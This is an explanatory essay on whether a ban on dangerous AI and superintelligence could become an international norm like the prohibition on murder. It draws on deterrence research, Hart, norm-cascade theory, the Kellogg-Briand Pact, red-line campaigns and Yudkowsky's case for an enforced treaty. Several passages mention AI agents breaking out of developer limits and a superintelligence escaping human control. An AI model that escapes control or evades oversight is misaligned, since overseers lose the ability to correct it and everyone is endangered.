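# Could the world forbid dangerous AI as it forbids murder? The case for and against international norms

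## How the prohibition on murder works, and what states lack

International norms on dangerous AI are rules, written or unwritten, against building certain artificial intelligence systems or using them in certain ways. No binding international rule currently limits how capable an AI system may be. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) calls the international response to AI "overwhelmingly non-binding". He says the main gap is the lack of red lines, especially for AI that people could neither control nor contain. A red line is a specific thing that AI systems, or the people who build and use them, must never do. Some people argue that the world needs a prohibition as plain and as widely shared as the one on murder, and that it can take hold before anybody can enforce it. Others reply that such a rule holds only if it is backed by inspectors and force.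 A third group thinks that rivals would never keep the rule, and that seeking one is a mistake.

The systems at issue are frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and superintelligence (AI that would greatly exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks). How much the comparison with murder helps any of the three camps depends on what makes that prohibition work among people and how much of that also exists between states.

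### Norms, taboos and laws

A restaurant kitchen illustrates most of the terms. Diners expect a cook to wash her hands, and other cooks would think badly of her if she didn't. That shared expectation about how people ought to behave is a norm, whether or not it is written into law. In most countries a legislature has also put it in a food hygiene code, which makes it a law, meaning a rule that a recognised authority has made binding. An inspector who visits the kitchen unannounced is doing verification, which means checking whether people are following a rule. If he finds rats and the council closes the kitchen, that is enforcement, the use of penalties or force against those who break a rule. A breach is any act that breaks an agreed rule, openly or in secret.

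A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it, which is different from considering it and deciding the consequences would be too severe. A cook who runs short of meat does not weigh the price of beef against the prison term for serving human flesh, and no hygiene inspector checks for it.

Social norms and laws can exist without each other. People queue without any law that tells them to, and on many roads most drivers exceed a legally valid speed limit. International law is further complicated because a treaty normally binds only the states that have agreed to it.

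### What the prohibition on murder consists of

The rule against murder is a norm, a taboo and a law, backed by verification and enforcement. Forbidding dangerous AI in the same way would therefore take more than a declaration.

The most obvious part of the prohibition is that people condemn murder. The anthropologist Donald Brown, in *Human Universals* (1991), listed a ban on murder among the features he thought common to every known society, though he noted that societies also justify killing in some circumstances. Killers seldom argue that murder is acceptable, and instead deny the act or call it self-defence or an accident.

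The core of the rule against murder is settled, though people dispute its edges. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has to count killings in countries with very different criminal codes, so it applies one definition regardless of each country's own code. Our World in Data's *Homicides* (2026) sets out the definition's three elements: one person kills another, intends to kill or seriously injure, and acts unlawfully. Terrorist killings therefore count as intentional homicide, while killings in self-defence do not, because they are lawful. The category is a little wider than murder in many codes, because it includes killers who meant only to injure seriously. People have argued for centuries about how much force self-defence allows, which wars are just and whether a state may execute prisoners, but these arguments have done little to weaken the core. People who disagree about whether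 execution is murder still agree that poisoning a relative for money is.

People also begin to learn restraint long before they can read a criminal code. The psychologist Richard Tremblay, who followed children in Quebec for many years, found that hitting and kicking are most frequent between the ages of about two and four, and that most children then learn to stop. By adulthood, the prohibition on murder is for most people a taboo in the strict sense, which they do not arrive at by calculation.

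Killing is also hard to hide, because it leaves a body, or a missing person whom somebody looks for, and often a witness. Two separate bureaucracies tend to record it, one in police and court records and the other in death certificates, and UNODC draws its figures from both. Police often fail to find the killer, but they usually learn that someone was killed. Much of the verification for the prohibition on murder therefore happens without anyone having had to negotiate it.

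Courts then decide who did it and whether the case falls within the core of the prohibition or at one of its disputed edges. Because they do so in public, under rules that both sides could have known beforehand, an aggrieved family has less reason to take revenge. The state can also overpower almost any offender, since few murderers, however well armed, can hold out for long against a national police force backed by an army. Some gangs can, and homicide rates are very different where they do.

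### A rule broken some 400,000 times a year

Roughly 458,000 people were victims of intentional homicide in 2021, or 52 every hour, according to UNODC's *Global Study on Homicide 2023*, as reported in Aurora Weiss's *Homicide Is a Bigger Killer Than Armed Conflict and Terrorism Combined* (2023). Totals for 2024 and 2025 can be estimated from the number of female victims and their share of all victims. UNODC and UN Women's *Femicides in 2024* (2025) estimates that 83,000 of the victims in 2024 were women and girls, and the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) puts their share at 20 per cent, which implies about 415,000 victims in all. For 2025, Arab News' *Five women killed each hour by relatives in 2025* reports UN figures of 78,000 women and girls and a share of 19 per cent, which implies about 410,000. These two totals are calculated from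 UN figures and are not UN counts. They are also rough, since UNODC and UN Women fill gaps in national records with estimates and warn that the results show magnitude rather than precise values.

The homicide rate is a better measure of how well the rule works. It was about 6 victims per 100,000 people through the decade before 2015, and the UN Statistics Division reports a fall from 5.9 in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, roughly one person in 20,000 dies by homicide each year. Few rules of any kind work as well, and hardly anybody concludes from 400,000 killings a year that the prohibition has failed or that governments should drop it. Part of the reason is that a single breach kills one person or a few and leaves everybody else able to respond, which may not be true of a breach of a rule about superintelligence.

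A low homicide rate does not by itself show that the prohibition restrains people, let alone which part of it does. In 2024 the rate was 0.9 per 100,000 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, more than twenty times as high, although murder is a crime and a disgrace in both regions. The UN Statistics Division connects the higher figure with organised crime and gang violence. UNODC's *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021* attributes around half of all homicides in the Americas to such groups, against 22 per cent worldwide, and describes sudden surges in Haiti and Ecuador when gangs compete. Condemnation alone evidently does not determine how often people kill. Where armed groups can hold off the police, the state lacks superior force, and the other parts of the prohibition do not fully make up for that.

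The history of homicide supports this too. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that homicide in Western Europe fell from some thirty or more per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to fewer than two in the twentieth century. Medieval Europeans already had the commandment against murder, but they had far fewer police and reliable courts and, Eisner thinks, less of a habit of self-control.

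Other norms can also weaken the prohibition. A society can condemn murder without reservation and still teach some men that they have a right to punish certain people. Partners or relatives killed about 60 per cent of the women and girls who were victims of homicide in 2025. Such killings have declined more slowly than homicide in general, and Arab News reports that the UN takes this as a sign that the crimes are deeply rooted in social norms and gender stereotypes.

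### Why people keep the rule

Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence* concludes that the chance of getting caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. The distinction between the certainty of punishment and its severity goes back to the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria.

The main evidence on whether harsher punishment deters crime comes from five studies. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people pay overdue court fines. In California, people with two "strikes" on their record faced 25 years or more in prison for a third, and their arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower than those of a comparable group with one strike. The effect was moderate, and the cost of so much imprisonment probably exceeded the benefit. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicide. Two other studies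 found no convincing drop in offending when young people reached the age at which they face adult courts and much harsher penalties. Nagin interprets these results as showing that a short sentence deters considerably more than no punishment, but that lengthening an already long sentence adds little or perhaps no deterrence.

NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the research agency of the US Department of Justice, makes a stronger claim, that the certainty of being caught is "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. This slightly overstates the case, because Nagin stresses that getting caught deters people only if it leads to something unpleasant. NIJ also cites the National Academy of Sciences, which found that existing research cannot show whether the death penalty raises homicide rates, lowers them or has no effect.

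The certainty of being caught may matter so much because arrest brings penalties that no court imposes. Friends and family turn away, and the offender may lose his job and his standing. Nagin thinks these informal penalties may far exceed the formal ones, and that they depend more on whether the police catch someone than on the sentence. Much of the law's force here comes from the norm, because detection exposes an offender to people whose opinion he cares about.

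Fear of penalties, formal or informal, explains only part of why people obey the law. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and petty shoplifting, and about half of them again a year later. The best predictor of obedience was whether people thought the act was wrong. The second was legitimacy, the belief that the authorities are entitled to obedience. The perceived risk of punishment had comparatively little influence. Legitimacy depended largely on fair procedure. People often cared more about whether police and judges had listened and been even-handed than about whether they had won.

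Tyler's respondents reported their own behaviour and were asked about small offences, so his result applies only loosely to murder. But it does suggest that a rule will be weaker if most of those it binds had no part in making it. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred were party to none.

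### From people to states

Applying these findings to governments relies on the domestic analogy, an inference from how law works among people inside a state to how it could work among states. Thomas Hobbes drew a similar comparison as early as 1651, in *Leviathan*, where he likened kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another and thought that individuals without a government would live in the same posture. He did not take the short further step of concluding that states, like individuals, could escape this condition by setting up a common power over themselves. He observed that rulers in this posture still protect the industry of their subjects, so the misery of lawless individuals does not follow.

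In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a more exact reason for distrusting the analogy. His argument starts from facts about human bodies. People can easily kill one another. If they had shells that made them immune to attack, the rule against killing would lose its obvious purpose. People are also roughly equal in strength. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the strongest has to sleep, so nobody can dominate the rest for long without help.

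Hart derives the appeal of mutual restraint from these two facts. A strong man who gives up the option of killing gains security that he could not provide for himself. Some people will still try to enjoy the protection while ignoring the restraint, so the system needs sanctions. Sanctions are feasible among people because those willing to restrain a cheat usually outnumber him and he is not strong enough to defy them.

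The gap in power between the strongest state and the weakest is far wider than any gap between two people, and states have no equivalent of sleep, which leaves even the strongest person vulnerable. A coalition that tried to punish a great power might start the war the rule was meant to prevent. Hart concluded that this inequality had given international law a different character from domestic law and had limited how far it could work as a system of organised force. International institutions have such limits. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise war, but each of its five permanent members can veto the decision. Those members include the United States and China, home to most of the companies at the AI frontier, so either country could block enforcement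 against itself.

Hart thought that rules could bind without organised sanctions, so he did not conclude from the lack of such sanctions that international law is not law or that states may ignore it. He also thought that states have reasons to refrain from war, because an attack by one state on another is public, other states may join in, and even a great power can seldom be confident of the outcome. These risks deter attacks, partly as police deter crime within a state. They would do less to deter states from breaking a rule about training an AI system, because training involves no army crossing a border.

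One reply to Hart is that technology changes who is vulnerable to whom. Nuclear weapons gave a few poor or small states the means to do unbearable harm to a superpower. If a superintelligence could escape everyone's control, it would threaten strong and weak states alike, which would give great powers a selfish reason for restraint. This seems right, but it differs from the reason Hart described, in which each person gives up violence in exchange for others doing the same. A government that feared the system itself would have reason not to build one whatever its rivals did, while one without that fear would have no more reason to hold back than before. The reply therefore depends on what governments believe about the danger, and their beliefs differ.

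Nagin's findings may apply to states more readily than domestic institutions do. If governments respond to threats anything like the offenders he studied, treaty drafters would gain more by making breaches easier to detect than by making retaliation harsher. But his evidence concerns individuals who faced a state much stronger than themselves, and nobody has run an equivalent trial on great powers.

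### Killing by states

The comparison is also awkward because the prohibition on murder has always exempted much of the killing that states do. The Sustainable Development Report (2026), an annual scorecard on the UN's development goals, excludes killing in armed conflict from its definition of intentional homicide. A soldier who shoots an enemy soldier in battle ordinarily commits no crime. Executioners act on a court's order, and most countries allow police officers to shoot in defined circumstances.

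This exemption is not small, though no count of war deaths measures it, because some killing in war is criminal and armed groups do part of it. The UN Statistics Division reports 37,163 documented civilian deaths in armed conflict in 2025, after at least 48,011 in 2024. It reports a further 13,165 deaths in 2025 where investigators could not establish whether the victim was a civilian. Soldiers killed in battle add to these totals. In quieter years, private killings far outnumber war deaths. The head of UNODC said that homicides in 2021 were more than four times the number of people who died in conflicts that year.

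The sociologist Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), defined the state by its claim to a monopoly on legitimate force, and the history of the murder prohibition fits his definition. Rulers forbade their subjects to kill but kept the right to kill for themselves, whereas a prohibition on dangerous AI would have to apply to rulers too.

An international ban on dangerous AI would work partly through companies. Chesterman observes that a small number of private firms decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, and when to release it, but that states can still regulate markets, impose costs and control strategic inputs, as the United States has done with exports of advanced chips. A government has, or could create, nearly everything that the prohibition on murder relies on to control a company on its own soil, including inspectors, courts and the power to enter and close its premises.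 A national ban on building some kind of AI could therefore resemble the law of murder quite closely. But nothing comparable obliges every government to pass such a ban, or to apply it to its own army and intelligence services.

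## The case for a shared prohibition before there is enforcement

Some people think a prohibition on a dangerous kind of AI could become established even though nobody can oblige every government to adopt it. They argue that penalties tend to go unused when few people think the act is wrong, so condemnation comes first. Once enough people regard an act as plainly wrong, voters will pay for inspectors, legislators will pass penalties and officials will apply them.

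Duelling shows how a penalty can go unused. In the American South of the early nineteenth century, killing a man in a duel was usually a crime on paper, but juries seldom convicted, because gentlemen thought it shameful to refuse a challenge. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in *The Regulation of Social Meaning* (1995), thought that laws barring duellists from public office had a better chance than the criminal law, because they gave a gentleman an honourable reason to refuse. He owed it to the public to remain eligible. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), mention the end of duelling as a possible model for reducing conflict between states. The example supports only part of the case for putting condemnation first. Exclusion from office looked promising because it worked with gentlemen's sense of honour, but it was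 still a penalty.

### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink describe how an international norm spreads in three stages. The first is persuasion by "norm entrepreneurs", campaigners with strong ideas about how others ought to behave. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured doctors were not spoils of war. Such campaigners always face an existing norm that conflicts with theirs, so they may have to behave badly by the standards of the day, as campaigners for women's suffrage did when they broke windows and refused to pay taxes.

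The next stage is a cascade, in which states adopt the norm largely because other states have. Many of these governments face no campaign at home. They respond to pressure to conform and want other states to see them as legitimate, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and no longer argue about it, and it is close to a taboo. Few people now debate whether slavery is useful or whether women should vote.

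Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm rarely reaches the tipping point between persuasion and cascade before about a third of states have adopted it. Their main evidence is women's suffrage. Campaigners needed more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, to persuade twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing. Some forty-eight countries followed in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel mines spread much faster. About sixty states, again around a third, supported it by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the treaty that December. The United Nations has 193 members today, so a third would be about 65.

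Getting 65 signatures would not guarantee success. Finnemore and Sikkink call their estimate tentative, and they admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or can predict when one will. Many norms never do. Reaching a third of states looks more like a stage that successful campaigns pass through than the cause of their success.

It also matters which states join. A state is critical, in their terms, if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France both produced mines, and their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 may have helped start the cascade. The cascade happened even though the United States refused to join. A mine ban does some good in every country that keeps it, even if others stay out, because fewer mines are laid, but a ban on superintelligence does little good if the one country able to build it stays out. The United States and China are therefore critical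 in a way that no single state was for mines. *ONU* (2026), from the Italian news site Key4biz, reports that Donald Trump said in Shenzhen in November 2026 that he wanted no global regulation of AI at all.

Even in Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, condemnation is not enough in most cases, because states also have to write an emerging norm into international rules and organisations before it can cascade. Written rules define what counts as a breach and give the norm's supporters a way to coordinate disapproval and sanctions. For example, after the Gulf War of 1991, existing rules on chemical and biological weapons helped states agree on sanctions against Iraq and on intrusive inspections. Women's suffrage was an exception, since it cascaded with hardly any international rules behind it. But a government that gave women the vote did not have to worry that its neighbours might secretly be doing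 otherwise.

### How stigma works on governments

One sign that a norm exists is that governments make excuses when they break it. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the United States' explanations of why it still needed landmines in South Korea, which it would not have bothered to give if landmines had been considered acceptable. Such excuses show that a government expects disapproval, but not that disapproval changes what it does. People who argue for condemnation before enforcement usually have in mind several ways that condemnation could change behavior.

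The most familiar reason to keep an unenforced promise is reputation. A government that breaks one promise may find other governments less willing to accept its next one. This effect is probably weaker than it sounds. The political scientists George Downs and Michael Jones argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has many reputations, and that a state with a poor record on human rights may still be a trusted trading partner. A government that built a forbidden AI system might lose little credibility on fisheries or aviation.

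Stigma can also work from inside a country. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that campaigners in a minority at home use international norms to strengthen their position, and judges can do something similar. In 2005 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that British courts could not admit evidence that foreign officials had obtained by torture. The judges relied on the common law and on the international condemnation of torture, and no foreign power had to threaten Britain. This does require courts that can rule against their own government on national security, which many states lack.

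Officials sometimes refuse to take part in acts they think are illegal, or make their cooperation conditional. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the head of the British armed forces, Admiral Michael Boyce, insisted on a clear assurance that the war would be lawful. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior lawyer at the Foreign Office, resigned because she thought it would be a crime of aggression. The attorney general gave Boyce his assurance and the invasion went ahead, so the norm against aggression caused the government some trouble but did not stop the war.

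Refusal might count for more in AI, because relatively few people know how to build frontier systems. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal for an international agreement, cite an episode from early 2026. Anthropic, a leading AI company, refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their own firms to keep the same limits. A government can look for another supplier, so one firm's refusal stops a project only if the others refuse too. That is a reason to make the norm as widely shared as possible, and also to doubt that a partial norm would be enough.

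In *Outcasting* (2011), Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro of Yale Law School described another mechanism, which is to shut a violator out of the benefits of cooperation without using force against it. They found an early version in medieval Iceland, which had courts but no police. A court could declare a man an outlaw, which removed the law's protection and allowed anyone to kill him. Modern outcasting is gentler. For example, members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restrict trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This gave countries that wanted to keep buying the chemicals a reason to join, and eventually every country did.

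Outcasting is already a form of enforcement, since exclusion is a penalty, and Hathaway and Shapiro call it one. It needs no police force or army. It works when the group controls something the violator needs and can't easily get elsewhere, and when members can tolerate the harm to themselves from cutting the violator off. Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, the machines that make them and access to large markets, so a group that included the main suppliers could exclude most countries very effectively. It is harder to see who would exclude the United States, which supplies much of this itself. Excluding China would also hurt the group's members, and American export controls already withhold some of the chips that the group could otherwise threaten to cut off.

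Some scholars also use stigma to explain why states have rarely used poison gas and why none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Hathaway and Shapiro illustrated their larger argument with an attempt to outlaw war itself.

### The pact that outlawed war

On 27 August 1928 fifteen states signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in Paris, named after the American secretary of state and the French foreign minister. They condemned "recourse to war for the solution of international controversies", renounced it as an instrument of national policy, and promised to settle their disputes peacefully. The pact created no court or inspectorate and set no penalty, and the parties understood that each of them kept the right to defend itself. The US Senate approved it by 85 votes to 1 in January 1929, and within weeks voted to build fifteen cruisers. More than sixty states had joined the pact by the end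 of the 1930s.

In *The Internationalists* (2017), Hathaway and Shapiro argued that the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which historians had long treated as a joke, was one of the most important treaties ever signed. Their argument depends on the law before the pact, which let a state go to war to collect a debt or settle a grievance and, if it won, made it the legal owner of the land it took. A treaty signed at gunpoint was valid. Neutral countries had to treat both sides alike, so it was illegal for them to outcast an aggressor by cutting off trade with it while continuing to trade with its victim.

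The Kellogg-Briand Pact outlawed war in 1928, but governments took some time to work out what had to change as a result. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In January 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise any gain made in violation of the Pact, and the League of Nations adopted a similar position that March. Japan kept Manchuria until 1945, but most governments never accepted that it belonged to Japan. Fifty years earlier, that refusal would have been very unusual. In 1945 the UN Charter prohibited the threat or use of force between states, and the following year the Nuremberg tribunal relied on the Pact when it convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war.

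Hathaway and Shapiro tested the claim against records of territorial change since 1816. They counted about 1.2 conquests a year up to 1928, but only 0.26 a year after 1948, or about one every four years. The average area taken each year fell from about 114,000 square miles to fewer than 6,000. An average state's chance of losing territory to conquest in any one year fell from 1.33 per cent, or about once in a human lifetime, to 0.17 per cent, or once or twice in a thousand years. They add that the victors of 1945 reversed most of the conquests made after 1928 and generally left earlier ones alone, as though the Pact had ended the old rules.

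The obvious objection is the Second World War. Germany, Italy and Japan were among the first fifteen signatories of the Kellogg-Briand Pact, and the Soviet Union, which joined soon afterwards, invaded Poland and Finland. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that a change this large needed time, and that the war was a fight over whether the new rule would survive. They may be right, but that would mean the rule depended on enforcement, on about the largest scale in history. It survived because one side defeated the other in a war that killed tens of millions of people.

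The timing also makes the Pact's effect hard to judge. Conquest declined after 1948, twenty years after the Pact, and by then much else had changed. The United States and the Soviet Union were acquiring nuclear weapons and building alliances across large parts of the world. Trade offered governments a cheaper way to get what land used to provide, and nationalist populations were becoming very expensive to occupy. Each of these changes could have reduced conquest without the Pact. Since there is only one history, the figures cannot separate the causes. They fit the claim that the Pact mattered only slightly better than the claim that it described a change brought about by other forces.

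The political scientist Dan Altman questioned whether conquest had really declined. For *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he compiled a list of attempted conquests that included many earlier studies had missed. Attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but attempts to take part of a state remained much more common than scholars had believed, and seizures of small areas with few inhabitants and no garrison had not declined. Governments that wanted land before 1945 often started a war and then occupied a large territory, whereas later governments more often seized a small area and hoped the victim would not fight for it. Altman concluded that the risk of war restrains governments more than respect for borders does.

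His finding ought to worry people who want a norm on AI. If he is right, states adapted to the rule against conquest by looking for breaches too small to provoke a response. A government facing a prohibition on dangerous AI could do the same by training systems just short of the forbidden kind, or by calling forbidden systems something else.

Russia's war on Ukraine is the hardest recent case. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, invaded the rest of the country in 2022 and then claimed four more regions. Even Vladimir Putin offered excuses rather than rejecting the norm outright. He appealed to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and staged referendums in the occupied areas. In October 2022 the UN General Assembly condemned the annexations by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Western governments froze around $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and cut many of its banks off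 from international payments. Nobody had tried outcasting on this scale against so large an economy, but India and China kept buying Russian oil. Volker Türk (2026), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, noted in *HRC63*, his opening statement to a Human Rights Council session in September 2026, that the war was in its fifth year. He also counted more than sixty wars involving at least one state, the most since 1945.

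There are far more states now than in 1945, which accounts for some of that number, and many of these wars are fought inside one country, which the Pact never covered. The prohibition probably made large conquests harder to keep and gave other states a common reason to resist them. It did this slowly, and its worst violators had already done their damage. A norm that strengthened over twenty years and through several breaches would still be well worth having for most of the harms that AI could cause, but it could come too late if a superintelligence escaped human control.

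### What people ask for in the case of AI

Rafael Reif, in *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, puts the most weight on shared conviction. Reif is an electrical engineer and a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He complains that the existing rules for AI are long documents written by lawyers for lawyers, and that if you asked ten people what an AI agent may do, you would get ten confused answers. He wants a "moral floor" that is short enough to memorise and agreed by every nation that develops AI models. His five sample rules include keeping humans in ultimate authority and forbidding AI systems to deceive people or evade oversight. He says that most of these principles are already part of how companies train their models, and that what is missing is a "cultural consensus" that an absolute floor should exist.

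Reif expects clarity to help with enforcement, because ordinary people can spot a breach of a short rule and object to it, whereas a company can argue its way around a long one. To support putting prohibitions before enforcement, he cites the Bible, where the Ten Commandments come before the detailed laws of Leviticus and Deuteronomy. The gap is shorter than this suggests, since the commandments appear in chapter 20 of Exodus and chapter 21 already sets the death penalty for murder. Reif accepts that a list of prohibitions cannot replace regulation and safety testing. He notes that AI agents have recently broken out of the limits their developers set, and he wants everyone who builds or uses AI to be accountable.

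Another difficulty is that his rules, such as "Do not deceive", address AI systems, but stigma works on people. A system that breaks a rule has no reputation to lose, so any shame has to fall on the company that built it. That company may not have intended or foreseen what happened, and people condemn an engineer whose bridge falls down far less readily than a poisoner.

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical depends on conscience, because an encyclical is a formal letter of teaching that no government has to obey. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII condemned the treatment of industrial workers. The date suggests a precedent for moral teaching that comes before law. Catholic unions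 and political parties cited *Rerum Novarum* for decades as they campaigned for better wages and conditions. But Leo XIII also wanted the state to protect workers, and some states had already begun. Britain had restricted children's hours in factories since 1833, and Germany had introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883. The letter therefore helped an existing movement rather than starting one. A letter on AI could play a similar part, particularly in countries where the Church has more influence than technology companies do.

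In his September speech, Türk called for more extensive safeguards. He said he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, and he called for "cast iron guarantees" of its safety. At a minimum, he wanted independent verification and an agreement on red lines among the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains. Including the supply-chain countries is sensible because they could cut off a violator. His office cannot impose any of this, but it can investigate, publish and embarrass. He also promised to write to the AI companies urging them to reduce the risks within their control.

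By November Türk had written the letters, which appealed to conscience, but The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way* reports that he still saw "no common rules to pace or steer AI development" and called some form of regulation a "no-brainer". He pointed out that even a bottle of milk has to pass layers of tests before it reaches a shop. He also suggested training AI on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is perhaps the best precedent for his approach. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948 with no means of enforcing it, and the two binding covenants that grew out of it came into force only in 1976. Türk recognises that such norms are weak without support. Elsewhere in the September speech he said that words of condemnation "ring hollow in the face of deliberate violations", and he urged states to back the International Criminal Court.

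The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* relies least on conscience, although people often cite it as the leading example of a moral appeal. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the campaign at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025 and manage it. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several senior Chinese researchers. They urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers imagine a binding treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate.

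The organisers' timetable comes closer than their demand to putting condemnation before enforcement. By the end of 2026 they would settle for a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers to the same effect. The treaty and its inspectors would come later. The organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rivals can agree, and report that six workshops in five countries each arrived at the same six areas of unacceptable risk, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. That is somewhat encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour having some, and none of them had to give anything up to agree.

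Supporters of the campaign argue in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, that fines and even prison cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. The developer probably did not mean to lose control, and afterwards there may be no court left to punish anyone. The same reasoning applies to shame, so the supporters want developers to prove in advance that a system will not cross a red line, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before switching the plant on. They doubt that the developers of many current language models could do so. To enforce that standard, a government would have to stop companies from releasing systems they had already paid to build, and it would need examiners with the power to refuse approval. Condemnation might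 persuade governments to appoint such examiners, but it could not establish whether a system would cross a red line.

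## The case that only an enforced treaty will hold

Hobbes thought a promise was worth little between parties who had reason to fear each other. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote in *Leviathan*. Two enemies may both want to disarm, but whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow and, Hobbes said, merely betrays himself to his enemy. A power strong enough to punish either of them makes it safe to go first, so it protects those who mean to keep their word as well as restraining those who don't.

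Some people who want a ban on superintelligence accept that condemnation helps restrain governments, but expect it to stop working once one government suspects another of building it in secret. They want a treaty enforced by inspectors, penalties and, as a last resort, military force.

### Yudkowsky's argument from law

The best-known recent statement of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from April 2026. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. He starts with how companies make AI systems. Engineers write a fairly short program, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system behaves roughly as they want. Nobody can read those numbers to see what the system will do. Learning to control something much smarter than people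 would take trial and error, and Yudkowsky thinks the first serious error would kill everyone.

He then asks whom a product can hurt. If it endangers only customers who know the risk, he would leave the matter to them and the seller. Cigarette smoke harms people nearby, so different cities and countries can try different rules. A superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet, which makes it a matter for treaties. If Iceland alone allowed the data centres needed to build one, nobody elsewhere would be safe. Yudkowsky made this point to people who were proposing a national ban on new data centres, and they later added to their proposal a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

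Yudkowsky thinks stopping one company would achieve just as little. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he runs, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would take jobs elsewhere and other firms would buy the chips. Yudkowsky thinks stopping 5 per cent of AI research would save nobody, because everyone would still die a little later, whereas preventing one coal-fired power station makes the world slightly cooler. He wants a rule that would put all the expensive specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

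He admits that this means force, and defends it by distinguishing lawful force from a bandit's. Lawful force comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. The rules may be unjust, but people can plan around them. A taxpayer, for example, knows that the state may jail people who refuse to pay, but she also knows how to stay out of jail. Under the ban he wants, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, would have to obey one more law but would not have to fear any other violence.

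Yudkowsky rejects private violence as wrong and useless. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, he wrote that such attacks leave every other AI company running and reduce public sympathy for the movement. He compared the reasoning behind them to killing puppies because your child has cancer, which wouldn't cure the cancer no matter how sure you were of the diagnosis.

One commenter on the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but doubted that states always provide it. Some states are capricious, and Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from norms the king had broken. The objection is stronger between countries than within them, because a government that bombed a foreign data centre would act as complainant, judge and police, and would not answer to courts the way police officers do.

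Yudkowsky would warn violators bluntly in advance. Suppose North Korea, which he says may have around fifty nuclear weapons, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats say that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shut down. He thinks North Korea would probably not respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk. Vague warnings are also dangerous. On one account, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's polite warnings for weakness. Yudkowsky sees no reason to use nuclear weapons here, and he calls the taboo against their first use one of the great triumphs since 1945. The taboo is an awkward example for him because no inspectorate enforces it.

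The reasons governments would agree to any of this are less obvious. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, discuss them in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that no leader who understood the danger would want to build a superintelligence. They concede that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think the real odds are much worse. They would reserve force for the few leaders who remain unconvinced, and would support even a war if one of those leaders chose to escalate.

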